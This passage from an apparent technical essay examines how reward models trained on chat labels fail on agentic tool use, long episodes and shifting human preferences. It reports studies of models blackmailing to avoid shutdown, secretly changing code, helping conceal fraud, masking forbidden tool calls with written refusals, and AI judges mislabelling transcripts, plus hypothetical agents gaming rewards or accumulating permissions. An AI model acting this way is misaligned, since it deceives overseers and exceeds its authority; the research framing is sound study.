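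The environment can also change without any training. A supplier may redesign its invoices, or a stranger may send an e-mail with instructions meant for the agent. But new observations can be a milder problem than new actions. If a few users in January pasted invoices into their chats, invoices were rare rather than absent among the labelled cases, which is a practical failure of overlap. The company can also create the missing cases by giving its agent a made-up inbox and asking people to judge what the agent does.

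### The same command as advice and as an action

Suppose a user complains that a laptop's disk is full. In January, the assistant suggests a command that deletes an old project folder, and the user decides whether to run it. In December, the assistant is working as an agent and runs the same command itself. A reward model that receives only the request and the command gets the same input in both cases, so overlap appears to be perfect.

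People may still judge the same answer differently depending on whether its command runs immediately. Suppose labellers compare a direct answer with one that lists the folder's contents and asks for confirmation. In chat, 70% prefer the direct answer, which gives it a reward lead of 0.85. If the command would run immediately, 90% would prefer the agent to ask first, which puts the direct answer 2.2 points behind. The January labels determine only the lead in chat.

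As with moving money, leaving execution out of the features only appears to restore overlap. A reward model could then apply the January verdict to a command that now runs, and comparing the texts would not reveal the problem. Giving the reward model the tool descriptions lets it distinguish the two cases, but its score for the unfamiliar one still depends on how it generalises.

Experiments on policies show that behaviour in chat often fails to carry over to tool use. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law in three matched versions, one for plain chat and two for a model with tools. They used fixed rules to check the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as bypassing a required approval. The last column below gives results under ordinary prompting with tools, only for requests that the model had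 refused in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

A low figure does not necessarily mean a model acts carefully. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. The matched prompts also differed in wording, because the versions used with tools specified which tools to use.

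Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusing. In four of the five models this pattern was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented only some of those calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. So something learned from chat carried over to tool use, but incompletely.

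A model sometimes attempts a forbidden action and refuses in words in the same episode. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of the most capable models at the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, about 5% of roughly 4,500 runs ended with a written refusal after the model had attempted a forbidden tool call. A reward model that read only the final message would count these runs as refusals.

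Most of the requests were jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. Much of the difference between models came from how often they used tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%, but Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%.

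Both papers tested finished models without controlling how they had been trained, so neither can show that chat-only labels caused the gap.

### Chat-only alignment data at Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4, sometimes did serious harm when acting as agents in fictional scenarios. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its training data for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour came from ordinary chats and included no tool use. Such data had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat.

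The researchers considered whether training had accidentally encouraged the harmful behaviour, but concluded that gaps in the safety data were largely responsible. They think that in situations the data did not cover, Claude fell back on patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

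Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on cases like the test. They generated scenarios in which an agent could reach its goal by unethical means, and used a language model to select only the transcripts in which the agent resisted. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by the score of the preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. They believe this was because the preference model, like Claude itself, was not well calibrated on what behaviour is appropriate in this setting.

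This is the study's only result about a reward model, and it is indirect. Kutasov and colleagues measured how a policy behaved after training on the selected transcripts, but do not report how often the preference model agreed with people about them. The judge was told to look for one particular mistake, whereas a preference model gives a general score that may also reflect tone or thoroughness. Even a filter that removed every bad action achieved little, so a poor result does not prove that the preference model misjudged the actions. Prompting the agent to reason more about ethics when generating the transcripts worked better, reducing misbehaviour to about 3%.

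A direct test would measure how often the preference model agrees with people's choices between pairs of agentic transcripts, and then do the same for chats. Apart from the filter, the study is about the policy's training data.

Other results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that chat data can be enough. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning environments in which users made harmful requests in chat. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for them. In the introduction, they write that this substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agentic tests, though in the results section they describe a small but significant improvement in how quickly the model got better during training. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the separate effect of the tools is unknown. Still, the model improved without any useful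 tool calls to learn from, so part of the original problem may have been that it behaved differently as soon as its prompt mentioned tools.

Training on 3 million tokens of chats without tools, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Reaching the same rate with agentic transcripts took about 85 million tokens. Learning to give good advice apparently improved the model's own actions too.

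The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, misbehaviour fell only slightly, to 19%.

Training on close copies of the test scenarios had narrower benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

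A reward model might also use what it learned from advice when it scores actions. These experiments did not test that. Most fine-tuned the policy directly on written examples, without a reward model.

Progress on one set of scenarios has not ruled out failures in others. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, built new simulated deployments and found new failures in models from several developers, including secretly changing code and helping a user conceal fraud. They searched for failures and adjusted scenarios to particular models, so their failure rates cannot be used to rank models or estimate how common the behaviour is in real use. The simulations also do not show whether missing labels caused the failures.

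They found that some Claude models, acting as judges, mislabeled transcripts when the prompt said that the correct label would be used to stop future models from refusing something on ethical grounds. Developers who use AI judges to label agentic episodes could therefore fill the gap in coverage with wrong labels.

### How reward models score tool calls

Several benchmarks test reward models on tool use directly. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz et al., 2025) introduces *FC-RewardBench*, a set of 1,500 user requests, each with a list of tools, a correct call and an incorrect one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the correct call higher. Many of the errors are small, such as setting the number of players in a game to 5 when the user asked for 6.

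Eight reward models that did well on RewardBench, which mainly tests chat and reasoning, gave inconsistent and generally weaker results here. Large language models acting as judges all exceeded 80%. Agarwal and colleagues then trained their own reward models on 180,000 examples of tool use, and the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters beat every other model they tested.

They also used the largest version to filter data, as Anthropic had done with its preference model, but with more success. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.5% on six tool-use benchmarks when fine-tuned on the highest-scoring half of a 16,000-example dataset, compared with 61.0% when trained on all the examples and 58.4% on a random half. Labels for tool calls were therefore useful for filtering tool-call data. The comparison with Anthropic is loose, however, because a correct function call is much easier to define than ethical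 behaviour.

A second team, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), also called its reward models ToolRM in *One Model to Critique Them All*. They started from seven public datasets of tool use and had five language models write alternative responses at each step. A fixed rule scored each response from 0 to 1 by how closely its calls matched the reference calls. They paired responses with different scores to make 30,000 comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about each pair and choose the better response. The method works without human labellers but requires a correct call for each step.

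They tested these models on 2,983 comparisons from a benchmark that they had kept out of training:

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | General model as judge | 57.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | General model as judge | 64.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | General reward model | 70.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | General reward model | 71.2% |
| ToolRM, from Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Specialised for tools | 71.9% |

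The table understates ToolRM's advantage over the best general reward model, which appears to match it, because the two faced different tests. A reward model that scores each response separately had to rank a pair correctly once, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. A judge that reads both responses together had to choose correctly in both orders, so independent guesses would succeed only 25% of the time.

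Even so, 71% is well above chance for a general reward model. Li, Tu and colleagues suggest that InternLM2 did well because its 2.4 million training comparisons covered dialogue, code and mathematics. A function call looks much like a line of code, so the training data may have included many of the relevant features. InternLM2's accuracy was close to 90% on some sets of single-turn requests but only 61.2% on conversations with several turns.

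Success on a tool call also does not show that a reward model can judge what happens afterwards. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark that checks only the name and arguments of a call can miss a fluent answer that contradicts the tool's output.

### Training on some tools and testing on others

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on some tools helps process reward models judge the use of others. These models judge single steps of an episode. Each of the nearly 1,000 test cases contains the history so far (including tool outputs), descriptions of the available tools, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one.

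The cases come from four existing tool-use benchmarks and were built in two ways. In some, a model followed a correct episode and proposed its own action at one step. In others, a model completed a whole episode and failed, and another model found the first wrong step and corrected it. Three language models then checked the labels. People reviewed a sample of 100 verified cases and agreed with 96% of them.

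Process reward models designed for mathematics or web browsing averaged 49% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 averaged 74.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 75.1%. Li, Yao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 542 cases from two of the benchmarks, BFCL and ToolSandbox. The other two, GTA and ToolTalk, supplied only test cases. One version learned to name the better action, another also learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and a third had further training by reinforcement learning. The table gives the simple average of the two published scores in each group:

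| Version of Qwen3-4B | BFCL and ToolSandbox (in training) | GTA and ToolTalk (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.0% | 64.9% |
| Trained to name the better action | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| Trained to imitate reasoning as well | 70.4% | 56.0% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 79.0% |

All three versions improved greatly on the benchmarks they had trained on. On the other benchmarks, the two trained by imitation scored 20.4% and 13.6% lower than the untrained model in relative terms, while the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 21.8% higher. All three had training cases from the same two benchmarks, so coverage alone cannot explain the difference. Li, Yao and colleagues think the versions trained by imitation picked up patterns specific to their training data.

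These test sets are small, with 118 cases from GTA and 86 from ToolTalk, so each score has a standard error of about four or five points. For the version that only named the better action, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 38.1% on GTA but hardly changed on ToolTalk. The GTA score is well below chance, so training must have taught this version to prefer the wrong kind of action there.

The BFCL results are also puzzling, because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the labelled action in fewer than half of the cases even though they were two of the three models that checked the labels. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 86.4%. It may have learned real rules of those tools, such as that a copy command accepts only files in the current folder. It may also have learned patterns in how the researchers constructed the wrong actions, which would not help a real agent.

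A poor reward model can worsen the performance of an agent that relies on it. Li, Yao and colleagues had reward models choose the best of eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. Those that had scored below 50% on the benchmark often produced worse results than using no reward model.

To create labels for the missing tools more cheaply, the researchers inserted mistakes into correct episodes from GTA and ToolTalk and trained on the resulting pairs. Accuracy on GTA rose by a relative 22% or more for both versions they tried. On ToolTalk, one version improved slightly and the other got slightly worse, even though the training data now included its tools. The inserted mistakes may not resemble the ones agents make.

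## Episodes longer than any that were labelled

Suppose the company now has labels for every tool its assistant uses, but to limit reading, the company cut off each labelled episode after 20 steps. In December the assistant takes 300 steps to reconcile a quarter's invoices. No labeller could have seen anything like the last 280, which is a structural failure of overlap. Overlap can also be weak within the first 20 steps, because small differences between the old and new policies add up over an episode until hardly any labelled episode resembles a new one.

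### What a cut-off removes

Many late steps resemble early ones. Opening the 290th invoice is much like opening the third. But some situations arise only late in an episode, such as when the agent finds at step 250 that the totals are wrong because of an entry it made at step 40. By then the agent is also working from a long record of its own actions, including its mistakes.

A cut-off also affects the labels that remain. If the company throws out unfinished episodes, it keeps only tasks that take 20 steps or fewer, which are probably the easier ones. If it keeps the unfinished episodes, labellers have to judge incomplete work, and they may judge it by what they expect to happen next.

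Long episodes can be scarce even without a cut-off. If the old agent had a 5% chance of finishing at each step, only 3.5 in 100,000 of its episodes would still be running after 200 steps. A new agent with a 1% chance of finishing at each step would get that far in 13% of its episodes. The overlap assumption would then fail in practice, even though the old agent could in principle produce episodes that long.

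### How small differences add up

The KL divergence of an episode is the sum of the divergences of its steps, just as a reply's is the sum over its tokens. Suppose each step contributes 0.05 nats, as when an even choice between two actions becomes 66% to 34%. The table shows the earlier limit on effective sample size for 100,000 labelled episodes. Its last column gives the exact effective sample size if every step is such a choice.

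| Steps | Divergence | Upper limit on effective episodes | Exact number in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 nats | 60,700 | 39,100 |
| 50 | 2.5 nats | 8,200 | 920 |
| 100 | 5 nats | 674 | 8.4 |
| 200 | 10 nats | 4.5 | 0.0007 |

At most 61% of the labelled episodes can be effective when episodes have 10 steps, and at most 4.5 of the 100,000 can be when they have 200. If each label compares two episodes, the divergence doubles and both limits are lower.

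The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the average squared density ratio of whole episodes grows exponentially with their length, even when overlap at each step is only slightly thin. Researchers call this the curse of horizon. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that these ratios are approximately log-normal under mild conditions because each is a product with one factor per step.

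### When it is enough to cover single steps

These figures treat a whole episode as one case. The main reply is that labelled episodes may cover the individual steps of a longer episode even if they do not cover the whole sequence. If people's judgement of an episode is the sum of a reward for each step, the labels only need to cover the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes in them.

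*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) illustrates the difference with an agent that walks around a ring of positions and earns a point for each clockwise step. If the old policy steps clockwise 40% of the time and the new one 60%, then 100,000 walks of 100 steps from the old policy are worth only 0.02 of a walk from the new one. Individual steps overlap much more. If the agent starts at a random position, both policies visit all positions equally often, so no combination of position and step is more than 1.5 times as common under the new policy. 100,000 labelled steps from the old policy are therefore worth about 86,000 from the new one, however long the walks are.

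The saving arises because many episodes pass through the same situation. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that individual steps need not be labelled. One can fit step rewards so that their sums match the labelled totals for whole episodes. The error under a new policy then depends on how well the data cover situations and actions, rather than whole episodes.

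Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a precise version for comparisons between whole episodes. Let μ be the policy that produced the labelled episodes, π* the best policy, and *d*ₕ(*s*, *a*) the probability of being in situation *s* and taking action *a* at step *h*. Coverage is measured by the largest density ratio at any of the *H* steps:

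$$C = \max_{h \le H}\; \sup_{s,a}\; \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}.$$

Suppose that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the sum of step rewards as an episode's score. Suppose also that the true step rewards are among the candidates, and that the functions used to predict future reward are flexible enough. With *n* comparisons, Ren and Xie's algorithm then finds a policy whose expected total reward falls short of the best by roughly

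$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on how people compare episodes.

Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total is at most *H*. To keep the shortfall at a fixed share of that maximum, the number of labels has to grow in proportion to *H*². Going from 10 steps to 200 would take 400 times as many labels, which is a large increase but far smaller than exponential growth would require. But the omitted constants depend on the range of possible totals, so they may also grow with episode length.

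This result does not help if the labels stop at step 20, because *C* compares the two policies at each step separately and is therefore infinite if the best policy continues past the last labelled step. The company would also have to assume that people judge a situation at step 150 as they would at step 15. That is reasonable for opening an invoice, but less so for asking the user yet another question.

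The saving also requires different histories to lead to the same situation. Language agents usually act on their whole history. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the context of a tool call as the user's request plus all earlier calls and their outputs. Two different histories then never count as the same situation, and *C* is as large as the largest density ratio for whole episodes. Getting the saving back requires assuming that some summary of the history, such as the state of the ledger and the list of open invoices, is enough. This assumption is feature-level overlap applied to steps.

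Ordinary RLHF needs broader coverage than Ren and Xie's algorithm, which is designed to be pessimistic about policies that the data support poorly. Jia and colleagues point out that if developers fit a reward model once and then optimise against it, the labels have to cover every policy that training might produce, not only the best one.

### Tasks whose steps do not add up

A sum poorly describes a task in which one bad step makes the whole task fail. Ren and Xie analyse the extreme case, where an episode earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, one of them right, and the labelled policy chooses at random. In 100,000 episodes, each right action appears about 50,000 times, so *C* is only 2. But a random episode succeeds about once in a million tries, so there is a 91% chance that none of the 100,000 succeeds. Every label is then 0, so the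 labels contain almost no information about which actions were right. Ren and Xie prove that, in the worst case, the number of labelled episodes any method needs grows like 2 to the power *H*.

Labels on single steps would solve the problem in this example, because 50,000 verdicts on each action are plenty. Labellers also rarely treat all failures as equal. They will usually prefer a failed reconciliation with 19 correct entries to one with 10, and that preference supplies some of the missing information.

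In another of Ren and Xie's examples, rewards stop counting after the first step that earns zero or less. An episode with step rewards of 1, 1 and −1 has a total of 1, and so does an episode with ten steps worth 0.1 each. A label on the total cannot distinguish the episode that went badly wrong from the one that made steady progress.

Additivity can also fail in more ordinary ways in the office agent's tasks. For example, the agent might delete the wrong folder at step 30 and restore it from a backup at step 90. A reward model trained on short episodes might give −3 for the deletion and +4 for the restoration, because labellers liked agents that fixed problems. The total is +1 for an episode that left everything as it was, so the agent could gain by deleting and restoring the folder again.

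An agent can accumulate permissions without taking any single bad step. It asks for access to one more folder at a time, always for a good reason, and earns 0.1 points per request, or 4 points for forty requests. People might object to an assistant that can open every file in the company, but the labelled episodes are only 20 steps long, so none of them contains an agent with 40 permissions.

Promises are hard to judge from short episodes because the agent keeps or breaks them later. At step 5, an agent might tell a supplier that the money will arrive by Friday, and labellers might like the friendly reply. But the reply's value depends on whether the agent makes the payment at step 180. If the labelled episodes stop at step 20, they may contain many promises without showing whether the agent kept them.

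Developers can justify adding up step rewards in all three cases by including more of the history in the description of the situation, such as deleted folders, permissions and open promises. In the extreme case, the situation is the entire history and the last step earns the whole reward. But each added feature makes overlap harder to achieve, so developers lose some of the advantage of scoring individual steps.

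In a pilot analysis of long tool-use tasks, Li, Zhang and colleagues went back to earlier steps in failed episodes and found that 95% were still unrecoverable one step back and 76% were four steps back. Labels on only the last few steps would therefore often miss the decision that caused the failure, although a more capable agent might have recovered more often.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also note that a log contains only the tool call the agent made, not the alternatives. They therefore get comparisons between possible calls from logged episodes with similar histories, a simulator, and a language model that predicts how each choice would play out. Only the logged episodes provide real outcomes for both calls. The simulator can supply many more comparisons, but it multiplies invented success probabilities along a path, so its comparisons are only as reliable as that assumption.

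### What labels on short segments measure

The company could cut long episodes into segments of ten steps and have labellers compare those. Labellers would then see late steps without reading all 300. But it is not obvious what they would be judging when they compare two pieces of unfinished work.

The usual assumption is that they add up the rewards within each segment, a quantity called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were instead. They measure this by regret, the amount of total reward that the segment's decisions gave up. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

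$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where *V**(*s*) is the total reward that the best policy would still collect from situation *s*.

Suppose one agent closes easy tickets and earns 3 points, but schedules a wrong payment for tonight, which lowers the best achievable future total from 10 to 2. Its regret is 10 − (3 + 2), or 5. Another agent takes over disorganised work, loses 1 point while sorting it out, and raises the future total from 4 to 5. Its regret is 4 − (−1 + 5), or 0. Using partial return, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of labellers would prefer the first segment, whereas using regret, it predicts that 99% would prefer the second.

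Knox and colleagues tested both explanations with volunteers, who learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, earning 50 points at its destination and losing 50 if it hits a sheep. After removing participants who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Guessing would give an average prediction loss of 0.69. Partial return lowered it to 0.62 and regret to 0.57, so regret predicted the choices better, though far from perfectly. The participants knew the scoring rules and could see the whole map, whereas someone who reads ten steps from the middle of a reconciliation may not know which decisions were good.

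The two explanations agree when both segments start from the same situation and run to the end of the task, provided actions have predictable results. The ambiguity therefore comes from cutting episodes short.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by partial return. The learned score then approximates an action's optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best available action and negative for any other, by the amount of future reward that action gives up. A score of 0 therefore indicates that the agent took the best available action, whether its situation was terrible or excellent, and doesn't imply that nothing valuable happened.

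With exact scores, this mistake does no harm. The best action in every situation scores 0, so an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action also gets the highest total. But suppose an estimation error gives the best action in some situation a score of 0.1. An agent that can keep returning to that situation can collect points forever instead of finishing. If every loop loses points, the agent has an incentive to finish even when it should carry on.

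In 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared adding up the scores with picking the highest-scoring action. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the better method was the one expected from the loops. The mistake is therefore often harmless, at least in small worlds, but it can introduce an arbitrary preference for stopping or continuing.

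Comparisons between segments of equal length also don't determine how much reward an extra step should add or subtract. Under partial return, adding 0.1 to the reward of every step changes no comparison between two ten-step segments, but it adds 30 points to an episode of 300 steps and only 2 points to an episode of 20. In the 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses a point for each step until it reaches its goal. If it gains a point per step instead, its best policy is to avoid the goal.

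One remedy is to include segments that continue after the task ends, with a reward of 0 for each empty step. This gives the labels a fixed point for the scale. In 30 grid worlds, it moved the score of the best action closer to 0, though not all the way.

Standard RLHF for chat mostly avoids these problems because it treats each reply as a separate decision and does not add up scores across turns. Knox and colleagues point out that picking the best reply at each turn is the right way to use an advantage. The problems arise when developers add up a score learned from short segments over an agent's steps.

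An advantage also depends on what the agent can do next. If the company installs an undo tool, deleting the wrong folder loses less future reward than before. The old score for the deletion is then too low, even though people care about their files just as much.

### How evaluators do on long episodes

Wang and colleagues built the benchmark Plan-RewardBench to test whether evaluators can judge complete agent episodes. Each of its 1,171 pairs contains two episodes in which agents had the same request and tools, and the evaluator has to identify the better one. The pairs come from four families of tasks: refusing unsafe requests, recognising when no available tool helps, planning complex work, and recovering from tool errors.

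Wang and colleagues compared three types of evaluator. Scalar reward models score each episode separately. Generative reward models, which developers train specifically for judging, read both episodes and write a critique before choosing. General language models acting as judges do the same without that special training. The best of each type averaged 69.2%, 66.5% and 70.0% across the benchmark's seven categories, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows how accuracy varied with the number of turns:

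| Turns | General language models as judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Wang and colleagues describe a sharp decline on long episodes. That description fits the scalar reward models, which fell by almost 13 points from their peak and ended close to chance. The language models lost 6 points but still did better on the longest episodes than on the shortest. Episodes about unsuitable tools average 2.2 turns and the hardest planning episodes average 20.9, so some of the variation may come from the types of task rather than their length.

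The results differ when length is measured in tokens instead of turns. Above 32,000 tokens, several evaluators did worse than chance. The steepest decline was among the language models acting as judges, which have to read both episodes at once, roughly doubling the input. The longest single episode has about 29,600 tokens, so any input above 32,000 must be a pair. Even the hardest planning episodes average only about 6,500 tokens each, so there are probably few such pairs, and the result may be unreliable.

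In this benchmark, a single bad step can determine the score of a whole episode. In the family on unsafe requests, an episode is scored by its worst moment. In planning tasks, an invented tool result earns the lowest score, however well the rest went. Wang and colleagues found that evaluators often failed to penalise a final safety violation that followed many harmless, successful turns. An evaluator that adds up good and bad steps would make this mistake, though they did not test that explanation. Scalar reward models scored between 49% and 59% on the unsafe-request family, which has only 51 pairs.

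The evaluators did much better at judging recovery from errors. The best scalar reward model got 75.4% of these pairs right, and the best language model got 74.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar models can use explicit evidence such as error messages. If so, features do carry over to long episodes in this case. But evaluators still sometimes rewarded an agent for repeating exactly the same failed call.

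The correct answers came mainly from a panel of language models. In a check of 291 pairs, two people agreed well with each other about which episode was better, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often these two people agreed with the panel. Wang and colleagues also did not vary the length of the episodes that the reward models trained on. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of a lack of long labelled episodes from the general difficulty of judging long texts.

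Imperfect evaluators can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each task in another tool-use benchmark four times and let an evaluator choose one attempt. Taking the first attempt gave a score of 48.7%. A scalar reward model with 66.5% accuracy on Plan-RewardBench raised this to 52.1%, and the best language model raised it to 55.1%. Always choosing the best attempt would have given 61.5%.

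Even Plan-RewardBench consists mostly of short episodes, with an average of 10.6 turns and a maximum of 64. If each step counts as a turn, the office agent's 300-step reconciliation is almost five times as long as that maximum. Earlier preference datasets for language models had even shorter episodes. Knox and colleagues note that in the best-known applications, each labelled segment is a single response.

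## Values that change after the labels are collected

Even if the company's January labels covered every reply, tool and long task that the assistant handles in December, the reward model could still be wrong, because people may judge those cases differently by then. For example, 70% of users might prefer a chatty reply to a terse one in January, but only 40% in December.

### Two descriptions of the same gap

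This change breaks overlap only if the date is part of the case. Otherwise, overlap holds and the change is a concept shift, so collecting a million more comparisons from January would just make the 70% estimate more precise.

If the date counts as part of each case, overlap fails under any sampling plan, because people always label replies before the resulting reward model scores new ones.

Both descriptions call for the same assumption. Let *s*ₜ be the chatty reply's reward lead in month *t*, and let δ be the most that the lead can move in a month. Then

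$$|s_{\text{Dec}} - s_{\text{Jan}}| \;\le\; \sum_{t=\text{Jan}}^{\text{Nov}} |s_{t+1} - s_t| \;\le\; 11\,\delta.$$

If we leave out the date, the left side is the error in an old label. If we include it, the left side is the error from using the nearest labelled date in place of the missing date. Either way, the January label is informative about December only if δ is small enough.

A share of 70% corresponds to a lead of 0.85. If δ is 0.05, the December lead is between 0.30 and 1.40, so between 57% and 80% of users still prefer the chatty reply and the old label is still correct. If δ is 0.1, the share could be from 44% to 88%, so either reply could now be the preferred one. Labels from January alone contain no information about δ. Labels spread over several months show how fast values changed in those months, but the company still has to assume how fast they have changed since then.

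### Four changes that look alike

When an old label conflicts with a new one, at least four things could have happened. The simplest is that one person changed their mind. A manager who enjoyed chatty replies in January may be tired of them by December. (The assistant may itself have caused the change, which raises separate problems.)

The mix of users may also change. Suppose 80% of January's users were students, of whom 80% liked the chatty reply, and the rest were office staff, of whom 30% did, which gives the 70% overall. If office staff make up 80% of users in December, the share who like the chatty reply falls to 40% although nobody has changed their mind. If the user counts as part of the case, this is a change in the cases, and importance weighting can correct it. The company would count each staff label four times and each student label a quarter of a time, which leaves about 30,800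 effective labels out of 100,000. This only works if the company recorded which users were students, and weighting cannot help with a group that had no members in January.

Labellers who work from written guidelines can switch their answers overnight when the developer rewrites them, whatever their own tastes.

Finally, people may answer the same question differently on different days even though their values have not changed. In that case an old label is as good as a new one, and a method that discounts old labels would waste useful data.

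Asking the same people again can separate this noise from real changes of mind, because noise should be about as common after a day as after a year. Suppose people who judge a pair twice in one week contradict themselves 20% of the time, and people who judge it in January and again in December do so 25% of the time. If noise is equally common for every person and pair, about 8% of preferences have reversed.

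### How stable people's answers are

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, they analysed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in varying order.

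People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three comparisons that almost everyone judged alike, and 86% to 88% of the time on three that divided the participants. Given how much people varied, two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same divisive question would differ about 20% of the time.

Much of this instability is what one would expect from close calls. On one comparison, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also answered more consistently when the two patients' rewards were further apart under a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their answers. Under that model, someone whose values stay fixed, with one patient's reward always 1.8 higher than the other's, still picks the lower-reward patient 14% of the time.

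Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the predictions of the same person's models. The models agreed 80% of the time on average. But when the researchers applied the procedure to simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models still agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency could therefore come from fitting each model to just 60 answers.

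Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with 404 people who completed three to five sessions, up to three days apart. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which is some evidence of real drift, though the correlation was only −0.12.

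Drift mattered most for people who were already hard to predict. Keswani and colleagues grouped together 153 people whose repeated answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median. For this group, a model trained on one session got worse as more questions passed, and the decline was clear in three of four tests. Models trained on individuals also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group.

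Newer answers are not necessarily better. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer patient characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should trust the later answers, or they may have grown tired, in which case the developer should keep the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from the choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

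These results cannot provide a value of δ for the office assistant, because they cover two weeks at most and concern hypothetical choices about kidneys. They also measure individuals' preferences, whereas a reward model usually learns an average over many people. If as many users switch from terse to chatty as from chatty to terse, the average preference stays the same.

Three months of newer labels for Meta's character model did not conflict with the older ones. The guidelines had barely changed, which could partly explain this, as could memorised pairs.

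### When the developer rewrites the standard

Changes to a written standard can be dated exactly. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026 that it had reorganised its public description of how its models should behave. The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

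OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* describes an earlier version of the Model Spec that gave default guidance on formatting and asked for a warm, empathetic and helpful manner. The October revision drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It keeps some stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively.

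*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the Spec. The new version no longer has separate sections on loving humanity and being curious. The principle on controlling side effects has moved from the root level, which only the Spec itself can set, to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. The absolute limits are unchanged, and Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar overall.

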